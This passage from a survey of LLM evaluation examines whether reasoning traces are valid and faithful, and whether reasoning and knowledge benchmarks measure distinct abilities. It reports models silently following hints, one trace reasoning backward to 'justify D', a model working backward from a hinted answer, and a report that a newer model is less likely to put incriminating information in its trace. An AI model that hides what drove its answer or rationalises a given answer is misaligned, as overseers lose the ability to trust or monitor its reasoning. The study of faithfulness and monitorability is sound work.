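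The engineering benchmark used the same problems and the same arithmetic check for all 11 models, but the share of correct answers flagged varied widely by model. The check flagged 0.6% of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's correct answers and 23.2% of Qwen3-235B's. Qwen3 showed about three times as many calculations, so it had more chances to make an error, but that is unlikely to explain an almost fortyfold difference. Comparing only final answers would not have revealed the difference between Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which had nearly the same accuracy (98.7% and 98.8%), although the check flagged 14.3% of Claude's correct answers.

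Many of the flagged slips are minor. In one of the paper's examples, a response gives 0.92979 to the power 2/3 as 0.95300 instead of 0.95263. But in a separate study of 300 responses, the arithmetic check and an LLM judge together found only 36% of the flawed steps that experts had marked in responses with correct answers.

The physics study is the most informative of these for frontier models, because experts examined how each error affected the argument. It suggests that these models fairly often write something false while reaching a right answer, but rarely reach a hard-to-guess answer without any valid argument.

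### When the right answer is enough

Someone who wants to know how many pens are left may object that only the answer matters. The physics study partly supports this objection, since 22 of the 24 false steps did not damage the argument for the answer. Answer-only scores can also provide good evidence about a model's process if the questions are new and hard to guess, because errors that cancel on one question seldom cancel on the next. A faulty method that gives the right answer one time in five has about a one in ten million chance of getting ten independent questions right. A model that does well on a large set of such questions must therefore have a fairly reliable way of solving them, even if its traces are untidy.

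People usually ask a model a question because they don't know the answer, so the steps of its reasoning may be the only thing they can check. If those steps include "3 × 12 = 38", a shopkeeper can see the mistake and count the pens again. The final answer alone, "30", would give the shopkeeper no reason to trust or doubt it.

Sometimes people need the steps themselves. A pupil who copies the trace learns a false multiplication, and a mathematician usually wants the proof more than the result. Nwadike and colleagues add that an AI agent may act on a step before it finishes reasoning. An agent that orders a price label for every pen after the first line of the faulty trace orders 38 labels, and reaching the correct total later doesn't cancel the order.

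Developers also need to know why a model fails, and scoring a wrong answer as zero doesn't show them. On the engineering problems, wrong answers from the four least accurate models still contained 46% to 59% of the milestones, far more than chance would produce. Experts who read 137 wrong answers from four models attributed most of them to calculation errors, which need a different fix than misunderstandings of the physics. GPT-5.4 mini's accuracy rose by 11.8 points with reasoning turned on.

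Grading the steps does not by itself separate reasoning from recall, because a model can recite a memorized textbook proof in which every step is correct. The steps do sometimes point to a remembered answer, as in the AIME problem that Claude Opus 4.5 answered correctly although its working led to a different number. Step checks are most useful on new or altered questions, for which the model has no complete solution to recite.

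A model's concise trace can also reflect the traces it was trained on. Models trained on iGSM usually calculate only the quantities that a question needs, and earlier researchers took this as a sign of planning. Puduppully and colleagues point out that the training traces contained no unnecessary steps either. When they trained another model on traces that calculated everything, only 40% of its traces for 15-operation problems had no unnecessary steps, compared with 99.9% for the original model.

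They also asked the original model about a quantity in the middle of a problem instead of the one at the end. On problems with 20 operations, the share of correct solutions with unnecessary steps rose from 0.4% to 3.7%, and on problems with more irrelevant information it rose from 1.3% to 9.6%. The extra steps nearly always led towards the quantity that the original question had asked for, so some of what looked like planning was evidently habit. But at least nine in ten correct solutions still had no unnecessary steps, so Puduppully and colleagues go too far when they conclude that the model fails to avoid such steps once the question changes.

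An invalid trace also doesn't prove that the model had no useful way of finding the answer. In another experiment, Puduppully and colleagues scrambled the opening sentences of the training traces. The model learned to write scrambled openings, so none of its traces could pass the program's checks. It still answered 60.1% of problems with 23 operations correctly, about the same as the model trained on clean traces (58.0%). Checking the steps shows whether the written argument is valid, but it doesn't measure what researchers call faithfulness, which is whether the model relied on that argument to reach its answer.

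## Whether the written reasoning produced the answer

Written reasoning is faithful if the model relied on it to produce its answer. Faithfulness is independent of whether the steps are valid. The pens problem, whose answer is 3 × 12 − 6 = 30, shows the four combinations of faithfulness and validity.

| | The model relied on the steps | The model did not rely on them |
|---|---|---|
| **Valid steps** | It works out 3 × 12 = 36 and 36 − 6 = 30, and answers 30 | It remembers 30 from a copy of the problem, then writes the same correct steps |
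| **Invalid steps** | It writes 3 × 12 = 38, subtracts 6 and answers 32 | It remembers 30, then writes 3 × 12 = 38 and 38 − 6 = 30 |

An evaluator can't tell the two valid traces apart by checking their steps, so to rule out recall, they have to find out whether the steps affected the answer.

Researchers can sometimes compare a model's written reasoning with its internal activity. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a trigonometry problem whose prompt included the hint "the answer is 4". The model wrote a derivation that ended at 4, but its internal activity showed that it had worked backwards, choosing the intermediate value 0.8 because it would lead to 4. Such analysis takes a lot of resources and is hard to apply to large models, so most tests of faithfulness use only the text.

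### Changing the trace

Four tests are common. The table applies them to the pens problem.

| Test | What the tester does | Result that supports reliance | Result that counts against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut the trace short | Keeps only the first step, or none, and asks for the answer | The model fails without the missing steps | The model answers 30 with no steps |
| Insert an error | Changes 36 to 38 and has the model continue | The model answers 32 | The model answers 30 without mentioning the error |
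| Paraphrase | Rewrites the steps in other words | The answer stays the same | The answer changes although the meaning has not |
| Add a hint | Says that a professor thinks the answer is 24 | The model switches to 24 and its trace mentions the professor | The model switches to 24 and its trace gives only other reasons |

An unchanged answer after paraphrasing the trace is weak evidence on its own that the model used the trace, because the answer would also stay the same if the model ignored it. Paraphrasing is more useful for finding models that rely on something in the wording that a human reader would miss.

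In 2023, Lanham and colleagues cut, corrupted and paraphrased the reasoning traces of Claude models. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that the models' answers depended on the trace much more in some tasks than in others. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) adds that larger models' traces seemed less faithful. A likely reason is that a larger model can solve more problems without writing out its reasoning.

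These tests can understate or overstate how much an answer depended on the written reasoning. Barez and colleagues give the example of a trace explaining that √144 = 12. When researchers deleted the step "144 = 12 × 12", the model still answered 12. It may have used that step originally and recalled the answer from memory only once the step was gone. An edited trace may also look so unlike the model's own writing that the answer changes for that reason alone.

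Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, inserted errors into written reasoning on a large scale. They took questions that Gemma-2-9B, a small Google model, had answered correctly in at least three steps. In each answer, they changed one step, deleted everything after it and had the model continue. For GSM8K, the school mathematics benchmark, they changed a number or an operation. For MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, they inserted misleading statements, such as a confident claim that a wrong option was correct.

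| Benchmark | Accuracy before the change | Followed the error to a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 86.5% | 3.9% |
| MMLU | 74.8% | 22.3% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 57.9% | 40.9% |

Jia and Mu conclude that the written reasoning mostly doesn't affect the answer on easy tasks but does on hard ones. They attribute 98.8% of the variation that their statistical model explains to difficulty, and almost none to the kind of error. The tiny share for kind of error is hard to reconcile with their results on multistep arithmetic, one of the BIG-Bench Hard tasks, where the tested model followed wrong numbers 64.5% of the time but misleading statements at most 24.2% of the time.

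A low rate doesn't prove that the model ignored its trace, either. A model that writes "wait, the problem says 3, not 7" has used the trace to find the error. Jia and Mu tried to separate such corrections from cases in which the model silently carried on to the right answer. The share of silent cases ranged from 4.0% to 89.2%, depending on the instructions they gave the LLM judge. The share of errors that the model followed is more dependable, since two human annotators agreed on whether the model had followed the error in all 500 cases they checked.

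### Hints that the trace leaves out

The hint test goes back to Turpin and colleagues in 2023. According to Barez and colleagues, Turpin's team arranged multiple-choice examples so that the correct option was always in the same position, such as B. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose B on new questions without ever mentioning the pattern in their explanations, and accuracy fell by as much as 36%.

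In 2025, Chen and colleagues ran a similar test, described by Young, on models trained to reason. They added six kinds of hint to questions from MMLU and GPQA, including an expert's opinion, an answer the model had supposedly given earlier, and an answer key hidden in the question's metadata. When a hint changed the model's answer, they checked whether the trace acknowledged the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's traces did so 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 39%. The traces that left out the hint tended to be longer, so a detailed trace is not necessarily complete.

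Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, reply that this test measures whether the trace reports every influence on the answer, not whether the trace itself influenced it. Suppose a professor's opinion leads a model to generate reasons for choosing B, and those reasons then lead it to answer B. The trace helped produce the answer even though it never mentions the professor.

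To test this, they took the traces that didn't mention the hint and replaced them with three dots. In many of their experiments, more than 20% of the answers changed, and in one about 60% did, so the traces behind those answers had evidently influenced them.

They also measured how much of a hint's influence passes through the trace. Let p(x, c) be the probability that a model gives the hinted answer to question x after trace c. Let x′ be the question with the hint added, and c′ the trace that the model writes after seeing the hint. Averaged over many questions, the two effects are:

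Direct effect = p(x′, c) − p(x, c)

Indirect effect = p(x, c′) − p(x, c)

Suppose the probability is 10% with the original question and trace. Adding the hint but keeping the old trace raises it to 25%, a direct effect of 15 points. Removing the hint but using the new trace raises it to 40%, an indirect effect of 30 points. When the hint was a professor's opinion, Zaman and Srivastava found a significant indirect effect for all three of their small models on all three question sets, even though the traces didn't mention the hint. When the hint was an answer in the metadata, the direct effect was usually larger.

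Their remaining argument is weaker. They sampled many traces for each question and estimated the chance that at least one of k traces would mention the hint, much as pass@k does for correct answers. For Gemma 3 4B and the professor's hint, this chance approached 90% with 16 traces. They take the rise as a sign that single traces are incomplete rather than unfaithful. But a model that mentions the hint in 10% of its traces would reach 81% with 16 traces, and someone who reads one trace would still see no mention of the hint nine times out of ten.

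Their LLM judge was also unreliable. Only 36% of the mentions it reported were real, and it found only 31% of the real ones. The conclusion held when they repeated the three-dots test using only traces that contained none of the hint's words.

Barez and colleagues accept that hint tests can overstate unfaithfulness, but argue that any notable degree of it is still dangerous. *Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, sides more with Zaman and Srivastava, and argues that traces that omit a hint are often more than after-the-fact justifications.

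A remembered answer can act like a hint that only the model has. If models often fail to mention an answer that is in the prompt, evaluators can't expect them to mention one from their training data. But the remembered answer may also guide the written steps, which may then help produce the final answer. In that case the model has used both memory and reasoning, and the trace shows only the reasoning.

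### Results from 2026

Young repeated the hint test on 12 open-weight reasoning models, using 498 questions. The hints changed 10,276 answers, and the traces acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of those cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, with no clear link to model size. It was lowest (35.5%) when the hint was presented as the model's own earlier answer.

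These rates depend heavily on the method. DeepSeek-R1 scored 39% in Chen and colleagues' test and 74.8% in Young's, which used more explicit hints. In *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025), Chua and Evans found that reasoning models mention hints significantly more often than other models do. Barez and colleagues report Chua and Evans's figures as 59% for DeepSeek-R1 and 7% for DeepSeek-V3, which was not trained to reason in this way.

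Even the ranking of models can depend on how their traces are graded. When Claude Sonnet 4 was the judge, Qwen3.5-27B ranked seventh of Young's 12 models, with a faithfulness rate of 68.3%. It ranked first, at 98.9%, when the grader was a keyword search backed by a panel of three other models. In a companion paper, Young (2026) argues that a faithfulness rate is not an objective property of a model.

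How often models follow a hint without saying so also depends on the kind of hint. Dhoot, in *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks*, tested 11 models and found that they often silently followed simple hints but hardly ever followed hints that required a calculation to use. Sometimes the trace shows that the model is arguing towards an answer it was given. In one trace, Claude Opus 4.8 reached option A, then wrote, "Let me reconsider the biology to justify D."

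A model may also rely on only part of its trace. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) finds that models often settle on an answer well before they stop writing. The trace up to that point was enough to reproduce the final answer, and the later steps had little or no effect on it, even when the model seemed to be checking its work. But removing those steps can't show that the model wasn't really checking, because a real check that finds no mistake also leaves the answer unchanged.

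### Correct answers without a trace

If a model answers correctly without a written trace, it must have remembered the answer, guessed it or worked it out without writing out the steps. Liu, Zhao and colleagues studied this in 11 languages in *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026). They used 250 GSM8K problems and their translations, and harder problems from the AIME mathematics contest. Their main models were three smaller versions of DeepSeek-R1, with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters.

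The researchers had each model write a full reasoning trace in the language of the question. They then gave the model only the first 0%, 10%, 20% and so on of the trace's sentences (in steps of 5% for AIME) and asked for an immediate answer. With no trace, the models solved around 20% of the school problems on the first attempt in several languages, including English, French and Chinese.

A partial trace may already contain the answer, so Liu and colleagues calculated a score that discounts such cases:

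Latent reasoning score = ∫₀¹ a(r) × [1 − g(r)] dr

Here r is the share of the trace that remains, a(r) is the accuracy at that point, and g(r) is the share of correct answers that already appear in the remaining text. If a model is right 60% of the time at some value of r, and the remaining text already contains the answer in a quarter of those correct cases, that value contributes 0.60 × (1 − 0.25) = 0.45. The table gives results for the largest model.

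| Language | School problems: average accuracy | School problems: latent score | AIME: average accuracy | AIME: latent score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.18 | 0.06 |
| German | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Chinese | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.13 | 0.03 |
| Swahili | 0.38 | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Telugu | 0.39 | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

(Average accuracy is taken over all the cutting points.)

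Liu and colleagues conclude that unwritten reasoning is common on easy problems, weaker in languages with less training data, and almost undetectable on hard problems. The drop on AIME fits Jia and Mu's finding that models depend more on their written reasoning when a task is hard.

The score is a rough measure of unwritten reasoning. In the pens problem, a trace cut after "3 × 12 = 36" doesn't contain the answer, but the model only has to subtract 6. A correct answer would still count as latent reasoning, even though the multiplication was written out. The score also falls when a model can't solve a problem even with its full trace, which may explain part of the gap between English and Swahili.

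To see whether the models used the same internal process across languages, Liu and colleagues estimated how highly each layer ranked the correct answer. The rankings developed in much the same way in all 11 languages. The internal states for languages such as German and Chinese were also closer to those for English than the states for Telugu were. The researchers infer that the models' reasoning is largely centred on English, although similar internal states don't prove that the models reason in English.

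Training also affects when the answer appears. Nemotron-32B, which shares a base model with the largest DeepSeek version, often wrote the correct answer in the first fifth of its trace and then kept writing. Its latent score for English school problems was therefore only 0.11, despite an average accuracy of 0.88.

### Memory or unwritten computation

GSM8K has been public since 2021, so the models may have memorized some answers. To check, Liu and colleagues took the problems that a model had solved without a reasoning trace in at least one of ten attempts. They changed one number in each so that the old answer would be wrong, and separately reworded each problem without changing its meaning. A model that relies on memory should keep giving the old answer after the number changes, and may fail on the reworded version.

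| Largest model, English | No trace | New trace allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Number changed: old answer still given | 32% | 20% |
| Problem reworded: correct answer given | 81% | 99% |

The researchers conclude that the models memorized some answers but mostly recalculated. The 32% figure probably overstates memorization, because about 10% of the changed problems had the same answer as before, and ten attempts make a model more likely to produce the old answer by luck.

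But the evidence for recalculation is also incomplete. The number test counts only how often a model repeats the old answer, so a model that gets the changed problem wrong in some other way scores the same as one that solves it. A model might also recall the original answer and calculate only when a number is unfamiliar.

The rewording test is also inconclusive, since a model can recognize a familiar problem in new words, especially if the numbers stay the same. The drop to 81% isn't clear evidence of memory either. A model with a 10% chance of solving a problem on each attempt would solve it at least once in ten attempts only 65% of the time, so it would fail some problems in the second round that it solved in the first, even if the wording were identical.

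A better test would measure how often the model gets the new answer right without writing out its reasoning. If it succeeds about as often as it does on the original problems, memory of the old answers can't explain its success, though a remembered method still could.

### What outside evaluators can see

To insert an error, researchers need the full trace and a way to make the model continue from the altered text. To measure direct and indirect effects, they also need the probabilities the model assigns to its answers. Open-weight models provide all of this, which is why most of these studies use them. Developers of many leading models don't share the weights or internal activity, so, as Nwadike and colleagues point out, outsiders have to rely on what the model writes.

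OpenAI, Google and Anthropic generally show outside users summaries of their newest models' reasoning traces instead of the originals. A summary can leave out a hint that was mentioned in the original, or make a confused argument look orderly. An evaluator who finds no mention of the hint can't tell whether it was missing from the original or lost in the summary.

Evaluators who see only the final reply have even less evidence. In Young's tests, a keyword search found signs of the hint in about 87.5% of the traces but only 28.6% of the replies. For GPT-OSS-120B, OpenAI's open model, the rates were 93.0% and 0%. Young suggests that the models suppress their acknowledgement of the hint, but a short reply would normally leave out most of the reasoning anyway.

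Developers can examine the original traces, but these may be getting less informative. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra can control what it writes in its trace better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to include incriminating information. The news site Forkast links Astra's less readable traces to "recurrent depth", a design that does more computation internally.

Outsiders can still add hints to the prompt and see whether the answers change. If the developer lets users turn reasoning off, they can also check whether the model does just as well without a reasoning trace. If it does, the trace wasn't necessary, and the evaluator needs new or altered questions to find out whether the model remembered the answers.

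## Whether reasoning and knowledge scores measure different things

The methods described so far examine one model's answers or reasoning traces. Researchers can also look for a difference between reasoning and recall in the scores of many models. If the two are separate abilities, some models should reason better than their knowledge would suggest, and others should know more than they can put to use. Two reasoning benchmarks would then rank models in much the same order, while a knowledge benchmark would rank them somewhat differently. (In the terms used earlier, this checks convergent and discriminant validity.)

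### Comparing rankings and answers

Rank correlation measures how closely two rankings agree. The usual version, Spearman's ρ, is 1 if the rankings are identical, about 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. For n models with no ties,

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / [n(n² − 1)]

where d is the difference between a model's ranks on the two tests. Here are invented ranks for five models:

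| Model | Logic test | Mathematics test | Trivia quiz |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| D | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| E | 5 | 5 | 4 |

Only A and B change places between the logic and mathematics tests, so Σd² is 2 and ρ is 0.9. The trivia quiz correlates at only 0.3 with the logic test and 0.5 with the mathematics test, which suggests that it measures something different. If it correlated at 0.9 with both, the rankings would give no reason to think so.

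Rankings ignore which questions each model got right. Item response theory uses that information to estimate each model's ability, θ, and each question's difficulty, b, on one scale. In the simplest version,

P(correct) = 1 / [1 + e^−(θ − b)]

A model has a 50% chance of answering a question correctly when its ability equals the question's difficulty. The chance is 73% if its ability is one unit higher and 27% if it is one unit lower. Other versions let some questions separate strong and weak models more sharply than others, or set a minimum chance to account for guessing, such as 25% on a question with four options.

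Researchers can use the theory to ask whether two tests require one ability or two. If every question has a difficulty of 0, and a model gets 73% of the logic questions and 27% of the trivia questions right, abilities of 1 for logic and −1 for trivia would explain both results. A single ability of 0 would wrongly predict 50% on each test. If the model had scored 73% on both, one ability would have been enough. Real data always contain some chance differences that a second ability can fit, so researchers hide some of the answers and check whether one ability or two predicts them better.

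### Reasoning and knowledge across 48 benchmarks

*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, published by Desai and colleagues in September 2026, applies both methods to 53 models. The researchers collected 56 benchmarks. Seventeen test capabilities such as reasoning and knowledge, and 39 test safety properties such as bias and refusal. The researchers grouped the benchmarks by what the designers said each one measured, often using the categories of HELM, the Stanford test program.

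They dropped eight benchmarks whose rankings they didn't trust. Four were saturated, and on the other four the scores depended too much on the format of the reply. For example, the prompt for one benchmark, bAbI, required one-word answers, but 52 of the 1,000 questions had two-word answers such as "west north". 47 of the models got all 52 of those questions wrong.

Model rankings on the remaining 48 benchmarks provided no evidence that reasoning and knowledge are different abilities. Except for summarization, two benchmarks for the same capability agreed no more closely, on average, than two benchmarks for different capabilities. This was true for both models released before October 2024 and later ones.

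The researchers reached the same conclusion from the individual answers. For each pair of benchmarks, they hid 20% of the answers and predicted them, first using one ability shared by both benchmarks, then using a separate ability for each. They scored the predictions by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher predicted probability of being correct than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

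| Pair of benchmarks | Average gain in AUC from separate abilities |
|---|---|
| Two knowledge benchmarks | 0.002 |
| One reasoning, one knowledge | 0.011 |
| Two reasoning benchmarks | 0.016 |
| One refusal, one over-refusal | 0.062 |

Assuming separate abilities helped slightly more for pairs of reasoning benchmarks than for pairs with one reasoning benchmark and one knowledge benchmark. Tasks designers call "reasoning" therefore differ from each other at least as much as they differ from knowledge tests.

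The last row shows that the method can detect a difference. Models score well on refusal benchmarks by turning down harmful requests and on over-refusal benchmarks by answering harmless ones, so a very cautious model does well on refusal and badly on over-refusal. This difference is easy to detect because a single ability can't raise one score while lowering the other. A moderate difference between reasoning and knowledge would be harder to detect.

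The choice of benchmarks made it even harder to tell reasoning from knowledge. The reasoning group included GSM8K and logic problems from a law school admission test, but also HellaSwag, in which a model picks the most plausible way for a passage to continue. Nwadike and colleagues would probably call that comprehension. The knowledge group included MedQA, whose questions come from medical licensing exams and often require a clinical decision. The researchers dropped eight benchmarks, including WikiFact, which asks models to produce facts without answer options. All the knowledge benchmarks in the item-level analysis were multiple choice, so they tested recognition more than free recall.

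The models also had little chance to reason in writing. GSM8K was the only reasoning benchmark whose prompt asked for a step-by-step solution. For multiple-choice questions, including the law school problems, the researchers limited replies to five tokens. A model that needs to write out its steps would have done poorly on those problems even if it could reason well, so the study provides little evidence about how models reason when they can write at length.

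### Format, bias and general ability

Psychologists have long known that scores on two tests can correlate because the tests use the same method, even if they measure different things. To check for this in the reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks, Desai and colleagues estimated how well a shared concept and a shared answer format each predicted the correlation between two benchmarks. The formats were multiple choice, free answers graded by exact match, and free answers graded by an LLM judge. The coefficient was 0.275 for format and 0.138 for concept, so format was about twice as strong a predictor. When they reduced the formats to two categories, LLM-judged and all others, the coefficient for format rose to 0.526 and the effect of concept disappeared.

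This result is hard to interpret because format and concept overlapped heavily. LLM judges graded nine of the ten refusal benchmarks and none of the reasoning or comprehension benchmarks. Much of the apparent effect of format could therefore come from the difference between refusing harmful requests and solving problems. The comparison also left out knowledge benchmarks. The classic design in psychology avoids such overlap by measuring every concept with every method. For recall and reasoning, that would require a multiple-choice test and a free-answer test of each, or four tests in total.

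The researchers also found that BBQ, a benchmark designed to measure social bias, seems to measure reasoning. One question says that Maria and John often go to the gym together, then asks who is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A biased model might choose John, but so might an unbiased model that reasons badly. BBQ accuracy correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks, with an average difference of 0.15 between the correlations.

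Desai and colleagues suggest that BBQ accuracy may measure reasoning rather than bias. But the rankings in their results didn't separate reasoning from knowledge, so BBQ accuracy may just reflect how capable a model is in general.

They acknowledge that their analysis doesn't remove the effect of general ability, which could raise scores on all the capability benchmarks and hide smaller differences between them. They also warn that vague definitions make it hard to tell a faulty measurement from a disagreement about meaning. Their item-level analysis assumes that each benchmark measures only one thing, which is probably false for some of them.

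### One factor behind many scores

Other researchers have used factor analysis to measure how much of the variation in scores a general ability could explain. This method identifies a few hidden variables, called factors, that would make many scores rise and fall together. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) applied it to the scores of 156 models on ten widely used benchmarks and found that a single factor explained 75% of the variation.

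Every benchmark had a loading on this factor, meaning a correlation with it, above 0.76. A benchmark with a loading of 0.76 shares 0.76², or 58%, of its variation with the factor. The other 42% is a mix of noise and whatever that benchmark measures that the others don't, so benchmarks may also measure more specific abilities even when the general factor is strong.

Haznitrama and colleagues may have found a reasoning test that measures something standard benchmarks don't. They gave models a version of Raven's Progressive Matrices, a test designed for people that involves working out the rule behind a grid of shapes and choosing the missing piece. Scores on the picture version had almost no correlation (0.09) with average scores on standard benchmarks. But the study tested only ten models, and they often misread the pictures, so the result may reflect their vision more than their abstract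 reasoning.

Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that a general factor is mostly a stand-in for model size, because larger models tend to do better at nearly everything. Kearns analysed 4,395 models on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks. The largest factor accounted for 72% of the variation that the factors explained. But the number of parameters explained only 47% of the differences between models on this factor, so training data and methods probably matter too.

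Kearns then let model size influence the factors directly and replaced the usual straight-line relationship between ability and score with the S-shaped curve of item response theory. The dominant factor split into three smaller ones, with shares of 41%, 36% and 14%. Kearns takes this as evidence that the general factor was an illusion created by size. But the thesis also reports a version with the curve and without model size, and its shares were almost the same (41%, 37% and 14%). The curve therefore seems to have caused the split, and size had little effect.

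The first of the three new factors was strongest in simple tasks such as counting objects. The second was strongest in tasks that require a feel for language, such as spotting sarcasm, and the third in tasks that require tracking a series of changes. None of them is a knowledge factor, because the data included no separate knowledge tests. But the results show that the number of abilities a researcher finds can depend on the shape of a curve.

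Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, come closer to comparing knowledge with reasoning. They analysed more than 4,000 models on six benchmarks, using a statistical model in which each answer depends on a general factor and on another factor specific to its benchmark. They then estimated how much each factor rises when a model has ten times as many parameters:

| Factor | Effect of ten times as many parameters |
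|---|---|
| General | 1.05 |
| Specific to MMLU-Pro | 0.52 |
| Specific to GPQA | 0.07 |
| Specific to BIG-Bench Hard | −0.05 |

MMLU-Pro is a harder successor to MMLU. Hardy and colleagues treat it as a knowledge test and the other two as reasoning tests, and suggest that model size improves knowledge beyond the general gain but adds little to complex reasoning. If so, knowledge and reasoning are distinct abilities after accounting for general ability.

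The labels are open to question, though. GPQA requires considerable scientific knowledge, and models gain much more from step-by-step reasoning on MMLU-Pro than on MMLU. The researchers also found that some of their statistical models still fitted well after they randomly shuffled the questions among the benchmarks, so a factor "specific to MMLU-Pro" may partly reflect something other than the subject matter. Larger models also did better on the reasoning tests, because the general factor contributes to those scores too.

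### How one total can hide two demands

Even if reasoning and knowledge are distinct, a single score can conceal the difference. Consider a test with 800 questions that need only a fact and 200 that need only reasoning:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Fact questions right | 720 (90%) | 640 (80%) |
| Reasoning questions right | 100 (50%) | 180 (90%) |
| Total | 820 (82%) | 820 (82%) |

The models have the same total but very different strengths. The total also gives more weight to knowledge, since a gain of 10 percentage points adds 80 marks on the fact questions but only 20 on the reasoning questions.

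Separating the questions into reasoning and knowledge groups doesn't help if each question needs both abilities. A model that recalls the necessary fact 90% of the time and then reasons correctly 60% of the time will get 54% of such questions right, if the two are independent. A model with the percentages reversed will also get 54%.

In *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?*, Paquin and Jain (2026) applied item response theory to the answers that 1,000 open-weight models gave to all 14,042 MMLU questions. They concluded that the total score mainly reflects factual retrieval rather than reasoning.

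Paquin and Jain used the benchmark's own division into STEM subjects (science, technology, engineering and mathematics) and other subjects, rather than sorting the questions into retrieval and reasoning one by one. They assumed that STEM questions generally require more reasoning. Non-STEM subjects account for 78% of the questions. Paquin and Jain concede that the division is imperfect. College biology, a STEM subject, requires a lot of recall, while formal logic counts as non-STEM.

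The models' estimated abilities on the two parts had a correlation of 0.965, which means that the two abilities share 93% of their variation. For most models, the score on one part therefore closely predicts the score on the other. Paquin and Jain emphasize instead that the correlation is below 1 and that estimating two abilities predicted hidden answers better than estimating one.

They also looked at what makes questions hard, using nine features of the text, such as how many operations a question chains together. In STEM subjects, questions with a higher share of names tended to be harder. In the other subjects, names made no difference, perhaps because they also help a model recall the relevant fact. This was the only feature whose effect differed between STEM and the other subjects under the strictest statistical test. Together, the nine features explained less than 4% of the variation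 in difficulty across the benchmark.

The practical effect on rankings is also uncertain. Of the 50 models with the highest total scores, 11 (22%) were not in the top 50 on STEM questions. But the STEM part is much shorter than the full test, so chance affects its ranking more. A random set of questions of the same size would displace about 14% of the top 50, and a set of randomly chosen whole subjects would displace about 22%. The STEM ranking therefore differs from the overall ranking no more than a ranking on randomly chosen subjects would.

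Guessing can also create a false pattern. At first, stronger models' scores seemed to drop much more than weaker models' when a STEM question required a longer chain of operations (the correlation between ability and this sensitivity was −0.77). But a weak model that already scores near the 25% expected from guessing on four-option questions has little room to get worse. Simulated models with no such difference in sensitivity produced an even stronger correlation of −0.90. When Paquin and Jain included guessing in their statistical model, the effect remained but was very small.

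Their data clearly show that non-STEM subjects dominate the total, but the claim that the total mainly measures retrieval assumes that those subjects mainly require retrieval. An earlier result they cite is more direct evidence for that claim. Asking models to reason step by step did not raise MMLU scores and sometimes lowered them, although it helped a lot on MMLU-Pro. If most MMLU questions required several steps of reasoning, writing out the steps should have helped on MMLU too.

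### Abilities that rise together

High correlations between reasoning and knowledge scores across models don't prove that the two are the same ability. Psychologists face a similar problem with people. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (Arkoudas and Batzoglou, 2026) describes fluid intelligence as the ability to solve new problems and crystallized intelligence as acquired knowledge and know-how. People who score high on one tend to score high on the other, but the two change differently with age. Fluid intelligence usually starts to decline in early adulthood, while vocabulary often keeps growing for decades.

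A simple calculation shows how a shared cause can hide two abilities. Let a model's reasoning score be the sum of a general part and a reasoning part, and its knowledge score the sum of the same general part and a knowledge part. If the three parts are independent, and their variances across models are 9, 1 and 1, the correlation between the two scores is

9 / (9 + 1) = 0.90

Reasoning and knowledge scores are closely correlated because both include a general part, which varies much more than the parts specific to reasoning or knowledge. Those specific parts are unrelated to each other.

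The correlation therefore depends on the range of models tested. Desai and colleagues included open models with 0.5 billion to 685 billion parameters, so differences in general ability were bound to dominate. Someone choosing between a few leading models is comparing systems of similar general ability. If the variance of the general part were 1 instead of 9, the correlation would fall to 1 / (1 + 1), or 0.50, and a model's particular strengths would matter much more.

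Kearns's data partly fit this explanation. The average rank correlation between the 19 tasks was 0.64, and it fell to 0.48 after Kearns accounted for model size. Size is only one source of general ability, so the remaining correlation may have other shared causes, such as the quality of the training data. It may also mean that the tasks draw on some of the same abilities.

A model can do well on one reasoning test and poorly on another. OpenAI's o4-mini scored 99.5% on the 2025 AIME problems, slightly higher than the company's o3. Arkoudas and Batzoglou had both models write proofs in abstract logic, where knowledge of the world doesn't help. On one set of proofs, o4-mini got 6% right and o3 got 22%. Arkoudas and Batzoglou attribute such gaps between AIME and proof scores to the mathematical knowledge and shortcuts that models can use on ordinary benchmarks. Another possible reason is that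 AIME requires only a final number, while the proofs require every step in an unfamiliar notation.

Training experiments could provide a better test than comparing finished models. Researchers could train one copy of a model on new facts and another on reasoning problems, then see whether each kind of training raised one score without raising the other. Hardy and colleagues have only observational evidence about the effects of training. After accounting for general ability, they found that models tuned to follow instructions did better on an instruction-following test but worse on MuSR, a reasoning benchmark. They did not tune the models themselves, so other differences between the models could explain these results.

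### Evidence from inside models

If recall and reasoning are different processes, they may produce different activity inside a model. As a model reads a question, each of its layers represents the text so far as a long list of numbers. Researchers can treat this list as a point in space and check whether reasoning questions and recall questions end up in different places. The simplest way is to average the points for each group and draw a line between the two averages. A new question's position along that line shows which group it resembles.

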